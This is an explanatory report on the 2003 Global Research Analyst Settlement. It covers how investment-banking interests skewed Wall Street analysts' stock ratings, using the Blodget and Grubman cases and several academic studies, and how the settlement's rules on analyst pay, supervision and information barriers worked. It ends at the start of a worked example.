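# Research analyst conflicts and information barriers after the 2003 Global Research Settlement

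## Why investment banks wanted favourable research, and how the scandal came to light

The Global Research Analyst Settlement is an agreement that US regulators reached with ten leading investment firms in April 2003. The regulators alleged that the firms had let their investment bankers, who raise money for companies and advise them on mergers, influence the analysts who told investors which companies' shares to buy. The ten firms paid about $1.4 billion and accepted detailed rules on how bankers and analysts could work in the same firm. Two more firms joined the settlement in August 2004, bringing the total to twelve. Parts of the settlement stayed in force until a court ended the last conduct requirements, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, consented in December 2025.

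Outside Wall Street, too, an adviser's employer may earn more from the subject of the advice than from the person who relies on it. A company that offers an AI model as an adviser can be in this position. The banks' case is unusually well documented because the regulators published the emails.

### What analysts do, and who pays them

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms or investment banks and publish research and recommendations on stocks for the firms' customers. *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, distinguishes them from buy-side analysts, who work for mutual funds, hedge funds and other money managers, and from independent analysts, who work for firms that do not underwrite the securities they cover. Most sell-side analysts follow a single industry. They talk to a company's managers, customers and suppliers,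 forecast its earnings, and summarise their conclusions in a rating such as buy, hold or sell.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), by the finance professors Michaely and Womack, describes how analysts' recommendations reached investors in the 1990s. About two hours before the market opened, analysts spoke on a conference call to the firm's sales force, who then phoned their larger clients. Small customers might wait for a printed report in the post. On the day an analyst issued a new buy recommendation, the stock typically rose about 3% and its trading volume doubled.

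Customers paid for research through commissions on trades rather than report by report, and those commissions were fixed until 1 May 1975. According to the *Financial Analysts Journal*'s review of Groysberg and Healy's *Wall Street Research* (2015), commissions of 20 to 30 cents a share could support a team of industry specialists. After the SEC abolished fixed rates, commissions fell steeply in the late 1970s and no longer covered the combined cost of trading and research. Charging investors for good ideas was hard because the ideas spread. Michaely and Womack note that institutional customers routinely used one firm's analysts and traded through another.

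Investment banking filled the gap. A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), pays an underwriter a large fee to price the shares and find buyers. A respected analyst could help a bank win that work. In surveys that Michaely and Womack cite, about 75% of the chief executives and finance chiefs who took companies public in the 1990s said the research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Banks also began to bring analysts in before the offering to examine the company and help market the deal, whereas analysts had previously started covering a stock after the offering was complete.

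A company about to sell shares wants an analyst who will recommend them afterwards. The bank wants the fees from this offering and the next, so it has reason to keep the company happy for years. Its bankers know which analysts help them and which lose them clients, and they have a say in the analysts' pay. In the 1990s, an analyst who contributed to underwriting could earn a bonus two to four times that of one who did not. This arrangement can produce buy ratings without anyone ordering them, although some banks came close to giving such orders. A Morgan Stanley memo that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 1992 set out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

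Reputation gave analysts a reason to be accurate, since their pay also depended on an annual poll in which more than 750 money managers and institutions ranked them. The poll was a limited check, though, because two of its four categories, written reports and overall service, had no direct connection with being right.

By the end of the decade, sell ratings had almost disappeared. Zacks Investment Research found in 1998 that 1.4% of analysts' recommendations on 6,000 companies were sells. The *Financial Analysts Journal*'s reviewer objects that half of all stocks must do worse than the median, but this assumes that ratings compare stocks with one another. Some banks based ratings on expected price rises, and by that definition an honest analyst could have found few stocks to sell in a long boom. That defence is much weaker after March 2000, when internet shares collapsed and ratings mostly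 stayed the same.

### The evidence of bias before the scandal

An analyst is affiliated if their employer has a banking relationship with the company being rated, as an underwriter does. Affiliated analysts might rate companies too favourably, but they might also be better informed, having seen the company from the inside while preparing its offering. Michaely and Womack designed their study to tell these possibilities apart. If affiliated analysts knew more, the market should react more strongly to their recommendations and the stocks should do better afterwards, whereas if they were biased, investors should discount their recommendations and the stocks should do worse.

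The study covered 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 in offerings of at least $5 million. It used a database of brokers' daily comments to collect every new or changed recommendation in each company's first year. There were 214 buy recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's own analyst and 102 from analysts elsewhere, and three sell recommendations, none from an underwriter. The study measured each stock's performance as its compounded return minus the compounded return on a portfolio of companies of similar size.

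| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Underwriter's analyst says buy | Another firm's analyst says buy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months from it | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend stocks that had been falling, which is when a client most wants help. Investors discounted this advice a little, though the difference in three-day returns is statistically weak, and they did not discount it nearly enough. After a year, underwriters' recommendations trailed those of other analysts by 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after controlling for company size, timing and industry. The most telling result is that at 12 of the 14 major underwriters, the bank's recommendations did better on companies it had not taken public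 than on companies it had. Poor analysts cannot explain that pattern, because each comparison uses research from a single bank.

The significance tests understate the uncertainty in these results because they treat the stocks as independent of one another. Of the 391 offerings, 279 fell in 1991, so their returns cover much the same period of market history. The paper also offers two explanations that involve no corruption. Companies may choose the underwriter that thinks most highly of them, and an analyst who has spent months bringing a company to market may become attached to it. Separating bankers from analysts would do little about the first and might only partly fix the second.

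Groysberg and Healy, according to the *Financial Analysts Journal*'s reviewer, found sell-side analysts' earnings forecasts more accurate and less optimistic than those of buy-side analysts, who presumably had fewer conflicts. So banking fees are not the only source of optimism. The legal paper *Conflict or Credibility* presents an argument in favour of the old system, that a bank's favourable research was a credible way to pass on good inside news that securities law made too risky to put in a prospectus, and that promising such research committed the bank to seek a higher offering price for its client. The first half of that argument is hard to reconcile with Michaely and Womack's returns, since stocks with good inside news behind them should not have trailed the rest. Their data do not test the second half, but a higher offering price also means that investors pay more for the shares.

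The emails provided evidence of what individual analysts actually believed when they published their ratings, which the return studies could not.

### Merrill Lynch and Henry Blodget

Henry Blodget was Merrill Lynch's senior internet analyst from February 1999 to December 2001. Merrill gave each stock two ratings, one for the coming year and one for the longer term, on a scale from 1 (buy, for an expected rise of more than 20%) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (sell). The SEC's *Complaint* against Blodget, filed in April 2003, compares his published ratings with his private correspondence. He never gave an internet stock a 4 or a 5. A junior colleague told a banking client that the scale ran from 1 to 5 "but we don't cover anything below a 3".

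| Company | Published rating | What Blodget wrote privately |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace | 1-1 | "a powder keg" (July 2000); "piece of junk" (October 2000) |
| Internet Capital Group | 2-1 | "Going to 5", with the shares at $12–15 (October 2000) |
| LifeMinders | 2-1 | "I can't believe what a POS that thing is" (December 2000) |
| Excite@Home | 2-2 | "as a standalone business, it's falling apart" (January 2001) |

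InfoSpace fell from $140 in January 2000 to under $14 in December, and Merrill rated it 1-1 throughout. One of Blodget's colleagues still believed in the company's long-term prospects and worried about "crushing the stock" and angering everyone who held it, so the emails do not prove that banking was the reason for the rating in this case.

The link to banking is much clearer in the case of GoTo.com, an internet advertising company. In September 2000 Merrill won the job of raising money for GoTo's European subsidiary and prepared to start research coverage in connection with it. When Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion, the analyst replied that there was no reason to own the stock, that the rating would be 3-2 without banking, and that the idea of independence from the bankers was "a big lie". Research managers also wanted 3-2. A banker wrote back that he had understood the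 plan to be 3-1 as soon as the shares reached $10, and that nobody wanted to see a 3-2. The shares passed $10, and on 11 January 2001 Merrill opened coverage at 3-1. When a client emailed that day to ask what was interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees, Blodget answered "nothin".

Four months later, on 25 May 2001, GoTo's executives told Merrill that they were leaning towards another underwriter for their next share sale. Within hours an analyst had sent Blodget a draft downgrade on valuation grounds, and he approved it with an obscenity aimed at the company. Merrill published the downgrade on 6 June, the morning GoTo announced its underwriters and left Merrill out. The shares closed that day at $23.78, barely below their $23.90 close on 22 May, when Merrill was still recommending them.

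The first distortion was small. The bankers' influence changed the long-term rating in the opening report by one notch, and the report was neutral about the year ahead, so an outsider reading it could not have detected anything wrong.

Merrill already had a written information barrier, a rule meant to stop information or influence passing between two parts of the firm. Its manual forbade analysts to show unpublished ratings to bankers or to the companies concerned, with narrow exceptions. Analysts showed them anyway, and the SEC's complaint against Merrill Lynch (2003) alleges that the firm did not adequately monitor their messages. The complaint also describes a case close to a controlled comparison. In November 2000 an analyst proposed to downgrade three mobile internet companies together, from 1-1 to 2-1. Merrill's bankers for one of them, Aether, argued against the downgrade on a call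 with research managers, and Aether's management then argued against it too. Merrill downgraded the other two companies and left Aether at 1-1.

Pay also tied analysts to investment banking. In November 2000 research managers asked every equity analyst to list his or her contributions to investment banking that year. Blodget listed more than 52 completed or potential transactions and estimated the revenue from deals his group had worked on at $115 million. Analysts did some useful work on these deals. They examined proposed offerings, and the internet group vetoed a deal when it could not support a favourable rating. Later reformers had to decide how to keep that screening while stopping analysts from promoting the deals.

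### Salomon Smith Barney and Jack Grubman

At Salomon Smith Barney, Citigroup's investment bank, the incentives were more open. The SEC's *Complaint* against the firm (2003) describes research as a cost centre, while banking revenue grew from about $3 billion in 1999 to $3.9 billion in 2001. Bankers reviewed the analysts in their sectors every year. Bonuses made up most of an analyst's pay, and the banking revenue the firm credited to the analyst was among the most important factors in setting them. In January 2001, none of the firm's 1,179 stock ratings was a sell and only one was an "underperform". The firm kept its rating system even though its head of research called this distribution "ridiculous on face" in handwritten notes. He also reported that the head of the division serving private investors thought the research "basically worthless".

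Jack Grubman covered telecommunications, and companies in his sector paid his firm more than $790 million in banking fees over three years. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him (2003), the investment bankers ranked him first among all the firm's analysts in his review for 2000, while the sales force that dealt with private investors ranked him last, with a negative score and hundreds of hostile comments. The firm paid him over $20.2 million that year despite the sales force's ranking. Grubman told a correspondent that he never worried much about reviews and had answered his boss's complaints by pointing to the trading commissions and banking revenue he brought in.

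Grubman's rating of AT&T became the best-known episode of the scandal. He had rated the company neutral since 1995 and often disparaged it, and AT&T's chief executive complained that this made it hard to do business with Salomon. In late 1998 or early 1999, Sanford Weill, who was chairman and co-chief executive of Citigroup and sat on AT&T's board, asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at the company. During this review, in November 1999, Grubman sent Weill a memo headed "AT&T and 92nd Street Y", which reported progress on AT&T and asked for help getting his children into the 92nd Street Y's preschool. On 29 November he raised AT&T from neutral to buy. The children got their places in March 2000, and Citigroup pledged $1 million to the Y.

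AT&T was meanwhile choosing banks for the share offering of its wireless business, then the largest in US history. Each bank's telecommunications analyst counted for 55% of its score, and Grubman received the highest possible mark. Salomon became one of three lead managers and earned $63 million. By the end of October 2000, six months after the offering, Grubman had returned his rating on AT&T to neutral.

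Accounts of the motive differ. In an email of January 2001, Grubman wrote that he had used Weill to get his children into the preschool, and that Weill had needed the vote of AT&T's chief executive, a Citigroup director, in a boardroom struggle. Weill acknowledged the "fresh look" but denied asking for an upgrade to gain favour with AT&T, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Analyst Was Asked to Reevaluate AT&T* (2002). The SEC took no position on the motive in its complaint, which charged that Grubman's report failed to disclose his conflict. Weill's position matters for the design of a remedy. He was senior to both the bankers and the analysts, and was neither himself, so a rule that kept bankers away from analysts would not have applied to him.

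The SEC's complaint against Grubman later describes ordinary pressure from bankers. After Winstar, a company he had recommended, went bankrupt on 18 April 2001, Grubman wrote that six similar stocks "must not remain buys". The head of investment banking phoned and told him not to downgrade them because that would anger the companies. Grubman made his first downgrade two months later and his last two in November. In between, he told the head of US equity research that most of the firm's banking clients were "going to zero" and that he had met "huge pushback from banking".

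### From the New York inquiry to the settlement

The SEC noticed the problem first. According to the GAO, the SEC reviewed industry practice and carried out targeted examinations in 1999, then reported preliminary findings to Congress in 2001. The case that forced action came from New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer. After a ten-month investigation, as Joyce (2002) reported in *New York AG Hits Merrill on 'Tainted' Advice*, Spitzer obtained a court order on 8 April 2002 requiring Merrill to tell investors about its banking relationships with the companies it rated. His office set out its evidence on Merrill's research in an affidavit to the court. Merrill won a short stay, but on 18 April it agreed to start publishing its banking relationships, CNN/Money (2002) reported.

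On 21 May Merrill settled with New York for $100 million, to be shared among the states. Idaho's version, the Idaho Department of Finance's *Settlement Agreement* (2002), sets out terms similar to those of the later 2003 settlement. Merrill could pay analysts only for work intended to benefit investors, and bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay. A committee had to approve every new or changed recommendation, and its chair's bonus depended mainly on how the recommendations performed. The agreement also forbade changing a rating because a company had given its business to another bank, which the GoTo emails appeared to show Merrill had done. Analysts could still join bankers in pitching for business if research managers approved, a practice the 2003 settlement would forbid.

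Soon after the New York action, state regulators, the SEC and two industry self-regulators, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), formed a joint task force to examine other firms. The two self-regulators' oversight of brokers later merged into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In September 2002 NASD fined Salomon $5 million over Grubman's reports on Winstar, according to CNN/Money's *NASD fines Salomon $5M* (2002). The regulators announced a joint settlement in principle on 20 December and the final terms on 28 April 2003. The table lists the payments from the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Disgorgement means handing over money gained through the alleged misconduct.

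| Firm ($ millions) | Penalty | Disgorgement | Independent research | Investor education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon Smith Barney | 150 | 150 | 75 | 25 | 400 |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | 75 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Merrill Lynch | 100 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 200 |
| Morgan Stanley | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 125 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Bear Stearns | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
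| J.P. Morgan | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Lehman Brothers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| UBS Warburg | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Piper Jaffray | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| **All ten** | **487.5** | **387.5** | **432.5** | **80** | **1,387.5** |

Merrill's penalty was the $100 million it had already agreed to pay the states. The other firms paid $775 million in penalties and disgorgement, half to funds for their customers and half to the states. These sums were very large for securities cases at the time, but modest compared with the business at stake. Salomon's $400 million was about half of what Grubman's sector alone had brought in over three years. Grubman paid $15 million and Blodget $4 million, and both accepted lifetime bars from the industry.

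Regulators alleged that bankers at all ten firms had inappropriate influence over analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later, but charged only Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill and Salomon with issuing fraudulent research. Five firms, including Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, allegedly made undisclosed payments for research, and UBS Warburg and Piper Jaffray allegedly received them. The firms and the two analysts settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no trial tested the evidence. The emails are genuine company documents, but the regulators selected them, and they come mostly from two famous analysts in the two sectors where the bubble was largest. They prove that banking interests distorted some research, but estimating how much of Wall Street's research they distorted requires studies like Michaely and Womack's.

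Federal judge William Pauley approved the settlement on 31 October 2003. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners settled later, in August 2004, on substantially the same terms. Besides making payments, the banks accepted a list of undertakings, known as Addendum A, which required them to separate research from banking, make disclosures, and offer customers independent research.

Other firms came under industry-wide rules. In May 2002, before the settlement, the SEC approved NASD Rule 2711 and changes to NYSE Rule 472, which limited bankers' dealings with analysts and banned paying analysts for specific banking deals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate accountability law of July 2002, then required rules to keep bankers out of analysts' supervision and pay reviews. NASD and the NYSE tightened their rules over the next three years, borrowing in part from the settlement. According to the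 GAO, the industry rules were looser than the settlement in some respects but included provisions it lacked, such as a ban on retaliating against analysts, limits on analysts' personal trading, and quiet periods around share offerings. They applied across the industry, where by late 2010 about 220 firms combined investment banking with research. FINRA replaced them in 2015 with a single rule on equity research, Rule 2241.

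## Who analysts report to and who sets their pay

Salomon's investment bankers reviewed its analysts every year, and Merrill's research managers asked analysts to list the deals they had worked on. Addendum A addressed these practices by changing who could supervise analysts, fund the research department and decide bonuses. Each bank had its own copy. The State of Maine's *Addendum A* is Salomon's 2003 text, and the SEC's *Addendum A* is the text for a bank that joined the settlement in 2004. Both have the same clauses on supervision, budgets and pay.

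### Supervision, lawyers and the research budget

Research and investment banking had to be separate units with entirely separate reporting lines, so analysts could not report to bankers directly or indirectly. "Investment Banking" meant everyone who worked mainly on banking deals, the staff they supervised, and their supervisors up to the management of the banking division. Under this separation, bankers could not promote, discipline or dismiss an analyst, or give orders to the analyst's boss.

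The heads of research and banking could still report to the same person, as long as that person had no "direct responsibility" for banking. Some shared superior is unavoidable while both departments belong to one company. But a chief executive is responsible for the profits of the whole firm, and Addendum A didn't limit how much of his or her pay could depend on banking. Sanford Weill was in a similar position when he asked Jack Grubman to take a fresh look at AT&T.

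A later clause partly filled this gap by requiring each bank to adopt policies to stop anyone associated with the firm, banker or not, from influencing research in order to win or keep banking business. That would cover a chief executive who wanted AT&T's share offering. It is much less clear that it would cover one who wanted a vote in a boardroom struggle, the motive Grubman described in his email.

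Research also got its own lawyers and compliance officers, so an analyst under pressure could consult someone whose job did not include helping bankers complete deals. These staff could still belong to the firm's general legal department and might ultimately report to the bankers' chief lawyer.

A banking division that pays for research can influence it by threatening to stop paying, so Addendum A required senior managers outside banking to set the research budget and allocate its expenses without bankers' input and without regard to particular banking revenues. The audit committee of the parent company's board, or a similar independent group, reviewed the process every year. Senior managers could still consider the whole firm's results, so a good or bad year for underwriting could change the size of the research budget. But they were barred from, for example, raising the telecommunications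 team's budget because of revenue from telecommunications deals.

This clause changed who decided analysts' pay but not where the money came from. Research still needed a subsidy from elsewhere in the firm, and banking was one of the few possible sources.

### Starting and dropping coverage

A bank can help a company by covering it, because coverage brings the stock to investors' attention, or by dropping coverage when an honest report would be unfavourable. Addendum A barred bankers from any say in whether the bank started or stopped covering a particular company, and barred the bank from considering actual or potential banking revenue in that decision.

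The clause had a large exception for decisions about whole categories of company, and gave as examples an industry, companies above a certain market value, and "all issuers underwritten by the firm". A bank could therefore decide to cover every company it took public, and any company choosing an underwriter would know that coverage came with the deal, although the bank could not promise the rating. Such a policy has a good reason behind it, because investors who buy newly issued shares want someone to follow the company afterwards. Still, the exception turned coverage from a favour for one client into a standard service for all of them.

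When a bank stopped covering a company, it had to publish a final report announcing the decision and giving the reason. Where practicable, this report had to be comparable to the bank's earlier ones. The requirement made it harder for a bank to avoid a downgrade by letting coverage lapse.

### The pay rule

Under Addendum A to the settlement, only research managers and the firm's senior management could decide analysts' pay. Another clause barred bankers from taking part in analysts' evaluations, as they had done at Salomon Smith Barney.

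A bank could not base an analyst's pay, directly or indirectly, on banking revenues or results. But it could relate pay to the revenues or results of the whole firm, which include banking. The following invented example illustrates how to calculate how much of the old incentive survives this exception. Three analysts each cover a company that is about to pay their employer a $20 million underwriting fee.

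| Invented analyst | Bonus arrangement | Gain from the $20 million fee |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% of the fee | $600,000 |
| B | 0.01% of all revenue, at a firm with revenue of $20 billion | $2,000 |
| C | 1% of all revenue, at a firm with revenue of $200 million | $200,000 |

Moving from A's arrangement to B's cuts the incentive from $600,000 to $2,000. Whether $2,000 matters depends on what the analyst stands to lose. Suppose a misleading rating would win the deal but cost the analyst $50,000 in future pay because clients would remember it. Analyst A would still come out $550,000 ahead, while B would lose $48,000. The pay rule could therefore work without removing the banking incentive completely, as long as it made the incentive smaller than the analyst's reasons for being honest.

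Pay linked to the whole firm protects research well at a very large bank but poorly at a small one that depends on a few deals a year. Analysts B and C both earn bonuses of about $2 million, but C's employer is a hundredth of the size, so a single deal changes C's bonus a hundred times as much. C would gain $150,000 from the misleading rating, even after subtracting the loss from damage to his or her reputation.

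Bonuses rarely follow a formula, and a manager with discretion can reward an analyst for a deal without saying so. Addendum A tried to limit this by requiring research managers and senior management to write down the pay criteria in advance. Research managers also had to record the basis for each pay decision about an analyst who had certified a report in the previous twelve months. The compensation committee of the parent company's board, or a similar independent group, reviewed the process annually. These records would expose a bonus that plainly departed from the criteria, but they would be less useful against a generous mark for "overall performance" from a manager who had a deal in mind.

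The rule also required banks to base a "significant portion" of a lead analyst's pay on measurable quality and accuracy. Lead analysts were those who had to certify their reports under Regulation AC, a February 2003 SEC rule that makes analysts attest that a report reflects their personal views. To judge quality, a bank could use ratings from its investing customers and sales staff, as well as independent surveys. To judge accuracy, it could compare the analyst's ratings, price targets and forecasts with what the shares actually did, and rank the analyst against other firms and market indices.

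Addendum A did not define "a significant portion" or say how to weigh accuracy against quality. A bank could rely heavily on customers' opinions, which depend on whether customers like the research as well as whether it is right. Banks could also consider seniority, productivity, the size of the industry an analyst covered and clients' interest in it, managers' assessments, and the market for hiring analysts. Considering the market let a bank match a rival's offer even if the rival valued the analyst partly for help with deals. Banks may have needed to consider it, because the analysts who had earned the most from banking now had the strongest reason to leave.

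### How one bank paid its analysts

Banks rarely let outsiders see what they pay. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, used payroll records for 1988 to 2005 from an unnamed leading investment bank. Their main tests cover 401 annual pay awards from 1994 onwards. They compared each award with the analyst's public rankings, forecasts, coverage and experience, and with an estimate of the share-underwriting fees the bank earned from companies the analyst covered.

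Pay was about 7% higher for each $1 million of those fees. Better analysts might cover companies that raise more money, so the study also tracked the same analysts from year to year and found a similar figure, 6%. An average share offering was associated with about 7.5% more pay, or roughly $86,000 for an analyst earning the 2001 median of $1.15 million. Fees from debt issues and merger advice made no detectable difference to pay.

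Clients' opinions mattered more. Analysts on the annual "All-Star" list, which *Institutional Investor* magazine compiles from a poll of money managers, earned 61% more than other analysts, holding the other factors constant. When the same analyst joined or left the list, pay changed by about 16%, so much of the larger gap probably reflects lasting differences between analysts. The label itself seems to have added little to pay, since being on the list no longer predicted pay once Groysberg and colleagues accounted for the votes each analyst received in the poll.

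The study found no link between the accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts and their pay on any measure it used. Inaccurate forecasters were more likely to move to a lower-status firm or disappear from the industry's database, so accuracy mattered more for keeping a job than for earning a bonus. The bank's research director had never tracked accuracy and considered analysts good if clients paid for their services, whether or not their forecasts came true.

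The researchers also saw the booklet the bank used to evaluate analysts in 2005, two years after the settlement. It recorded ratings from clients and the sales force, the returns on buy recommendations, the market value of the companies covered, the number of reports and forecast changes, and the number of individual meetings with clients, which averaged 140 a year. It did not include underwriting fees, but this is weak evidence that deals no longer affected pay. The bank's staff said they had used similar measures in earlier years, when fees clearly predicted pay, so managers could take fees into account even if the evaluation form left them out.

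It is unknown whether the settlement changed pay at this bank, because the bank restricted what the researchers could test and the records end too soon after 2003. Median pay fell to $647,500 by 2005, but pay there had always risen and fallen with stock market activity, which also declined after 2001. Data from a second large bank for 1988 to 1993 gave similar results, so the first bank is less likely to have been unusual, but both sets of records mostly cover the years before the settlement.

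### What analysts said ten years later

For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) emailed a survey to 3,341 sell-side analysts in January 2013, about ten years after the settlement. They received 365 replies and interviewed 18 of those who replied. Analysts rated the importance of nine possible influences on their pay from 0 to 6. In the table, "very important" means a score of 5 or 6 and "not important" means a score of 0 or 1.

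| Influence on the analyst's pay | Very important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Industry knowledge | 72% | 2% |
| Standing in analyst rankings or client votes | 67% | 5% |
| Professional integrity | 64% | 4% |
| Accessibility and responsiveness | 64% | 2% |
| Relationship with managers of the companies covered | 45% | 7% |
| Success at generating underwriting business or trading commissions | 44% | 20% |
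| Written reports | 39% | 3% |
| Profitable stock recommendations | 35% | 6% |
| Accurate and timely earnings forecasts | 24% | 8% |

The 44% figure cannot show whether firms still paid analysts for banking deals, because the question combined banking revenue with trading commissions. Addendum A never stopped a bank from rewarding an analyst for commissions, so an analyst who brought in commissions and had nothing to do with banking would give the same answer as one whose pay still depended on deals.

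The survey has other limits. Only 11% of the analysts replied. The researchers drew their sample from a database covering more than 1,000 firms, and the settlement bound twelve of those firms. Integrity and knowledge are also flattering answers, and an analyst whose bonus depended on deals would have had good reason not to admit it. The last-place rankings of profitable recommendations and accurate forecasts are more informative, because analysts gain nothing by playing those down. The forecast ranking also agrees with the payroll data.

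In response to a separate question about what influenced the decision to cover a company, 21% of analysts said the company's banking relationship with their employer was very important, and 33% said it was not important. Considering that relationship did not necessarily break the rules, even at a sanctioned bank, because of the exception for categories of company.

In interviews, analysts described how banking can still influence them when their pay is linked to the whole firm. One said colleagues were still "very, very reluctant" to upset the bankers because, although their pay did not depend on banking, they knew it was much more profitable than their own business. Among the analysts who answered questions about recommendations, 24% said their research managers had at some time pressed them to be more favourable than their research supported, and 15% had felt pressure to be less favourable.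 Most interviewees had never experienced either, and those with long careers said the pressure had declined. The survey did not cover the managers' motives. But Addendum A had made research managers responsible for analysts' pay, so separation from bankers did not protect analysts if the managers themselves were considering the interests of banking.

### Commissions, access and the influence of large clients

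Trading commissions give even analysts with no link to banking a reason to be optimistic. Green, Jame and colleagues (2011) found that a broker's share of trading in a stock rises for five days after it issues a recommendation. More clients can act on a favourable recommendation, because any client can buy a stock but only those who own it, or are willing to bet on its fall, can act on advice to sell. One analyst told Brown and colleagues that about two-thirds of the firm's clients were funds that never bet on falling prices. Those funds could act on a sell rating only by owning less of the stock or none of it.

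Company managers can also influence analysts by controlling access to themselves. More than half of the analysts surveyed spoke directly with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they covered at least five times a year, and they rated private phone calls as the most useful form of contact. About a quarter thought they would very likely lose access to management if they issued a recommendation well below other analysts'. After one interviewee lowered a rating, the company immediately canceled a tour of investors that the analyst had arranged. Brokers that lose access can lose money as well as information, because investors pay them for meetings with executives and a company can refuse to attend the conference of a firm that rates it a sell. The settlement's clauses on reporting lines and pay did not address this pressure because it does not involve bankers.

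Large investors are the main source of pressure against inflated ratings. Mutual funds, hedge funds and other institutions regularly vote on which brokers' research and service have helped them, and use the votes to decide where to send their trading commissions. In the survey, 83% of analysts called these votes very important to their careers, compared with 37% for the *Institutional Investor* list. One analyst said that votes determined how the firm divided a quarter of its bonus pool. If institutions dislike being misled, an analyst who inflates a rating risks losing votes, commissions and pay.

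Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005) tested this argument in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, using ratings from 1994 to 2000, before the settlement. For 6,337 companies, they compared each rating by an analyst at one of the 16 largest underwriters with the median of all analysts covering the company. Ratings were more favourable when the analyst's bank had handled more of the company's past share and debt issues or had a larger brokerage sales force. They were less favourable when institutions owned more of the company's shares. An analyst had a 24% chance of rating a company above the median, and this chance was six percentage points higher when institutional ownership was one standard deviation lower.

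Analysts might have chosen to cover companies that institutions already owned, so Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the largest companies in each industry, which big banks can hardly avoid covering. The result held, as it did when they modelled the choice of coverage directly. Analysts were quicker to change their ratings after a sharp fall in the share price when institutions owned more of the stock. An institution that already owns a stock may resent a downgrade, but only 7% of the analysts in the 2013 survey thought a low recommendation very likely to damage relations with such clients.

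The restraint was real but limited. The study compares analysts with one another, so it cannot detect optimism that all of them shared, and its data come from the years when sell ratings almost disappeared. Institutions owned more than half of the average company in the sample, and this did not prevent the scandal. The votes reward honesty, but they also reward analysts who keep executives happy, because clients want meetings with executives and these analysts are better placed to arrange them. Addendum A strengthened both effects by letting banks count customers' evaluations as a measure of quality.

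Small investors benefit least from this mechanism because they have no comparable vote. In the 2013 survey, 81% of analysts said hedge funds were very important clients of their employer, and 13% said the same of individual brokerage customers. Ratings were also most generous, relative to other analysts' ratings, for stocks with the lowest institutional ownership.

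## What analysts and bankers may say to each other

Changing who set analysts' pay did not stop bankers from phoning them, as Salomon's head of investment banking had phoned Jack Grubman to prevent downgrades. Addendum A therefore banned almost all communication between research and investment banking, with listed exceptions for what a bank needed to sell shares. Wall Street firms had used information barriers since about 1970, but for a different purpose.

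### The older barrier against leaks

In June 1966 the aircraft maker Douglas was preparing to sell convertible bonds. Its officials warned an employee in Merrill Lynch's underwriting group that earnings were about to fall sharply. According to Institutional Investor's *A Crime Foretold*, the employee told Merrill's research department, in line with the firm's policy at the time. The SEC alleged that the department then told institutional clients. Time magazine reported that SEC staff accused Merrill of tipping off 15 of its largest customers, who sold their Douglas shares just before the price plunged, while thousands of small investors knew nothing. Merrill denied the charge. According to a later SEC decision on other firms in the case, the alleged violations took place within about five days.

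The legal scholar Dolgopolov, in *The Origins of Modern Regulation of Information Flows in Securities Markets*, traces information barriers to the SEC's enforcement cases of this period, including the one against Merrill. He connects the cases to fixed trading commissions, because brokers who could not compete on price gave clients inside information to bring in commission revenue.

Since 1988, federal law has required brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information, according to Mondaq's *SEC charges broker-dealer for failure to protect against insider trading by employees*. A 1991 memorandum from the two industry self-regulators, republished by FINRA, set minimum standards for these information barriers. Firms had to put their procedures in a formal manual because a "loose mixture" of memos and handbook excerpts was not adequate.

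Earlier information barriers protected secrets. A banker who learns that a client's earnings are collapsing must not let traders or favoured customers find out before the public does. But the phone call to Grubman contained no such secret, so a barrier against leaks would not have stopped it. The settlement's barrier also had to keep bankers from telling analysts what they wanted.

Pressure on analysts is harder to detect than a leak. Leaked news often causes unusual trading before an announcement, which investigators can look for, but a rating inflated under pressure can look like an honest mistake. Investigators can check whether a banker and an analyst talked more easily than they can determine how the conversation affected a rating, which is a good reason to start from a ban on talking.

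### Separate rooms and a default of silence

Addendum A required banks to keep analysts and bankers physically apart, so that information would not pass between them either on purpose or by accident. The SEC's text did not specify separate floors or buildings, so each bank had to decide what was enough. Distance does little to prevent deliberate pressure, since most of the pressure in the regulators' evidence was applied by phone and email. It is more useful for preventing overheard calls and remarks in the corridor, which leave no record for a compliance officer to find.

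The banks also had to create and enforce firewalls blocking all communication between research and banking, apart from the listed exceptions. The industry-wide rules let bankers check the facts in a draft research report, which the settlement did not permit. The GAO reports that in 2005 staff at the self-regulators recommended ending this practice because it raised doubts about the research's objectivity.

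Some exceptions let analysts and bankers talk freely about anything unrelated to research or banking, attend the same large conferences and company meetings, and discuss legal questions if a lawyer or compliance officer was present. The managers of the two departments could also sit together on committees that discussed the firm's general business, including both departments' plans. Research managers, who decided analysts' pay, could therefore learn where the bankers hoped to win business.

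### One share offering from pitch to sale

To illustrate the remaining exceptions, suppose a private medical device company is considering selling shares to the public, and a bank bound by the original 2003 terms wants to underwrite the offering.

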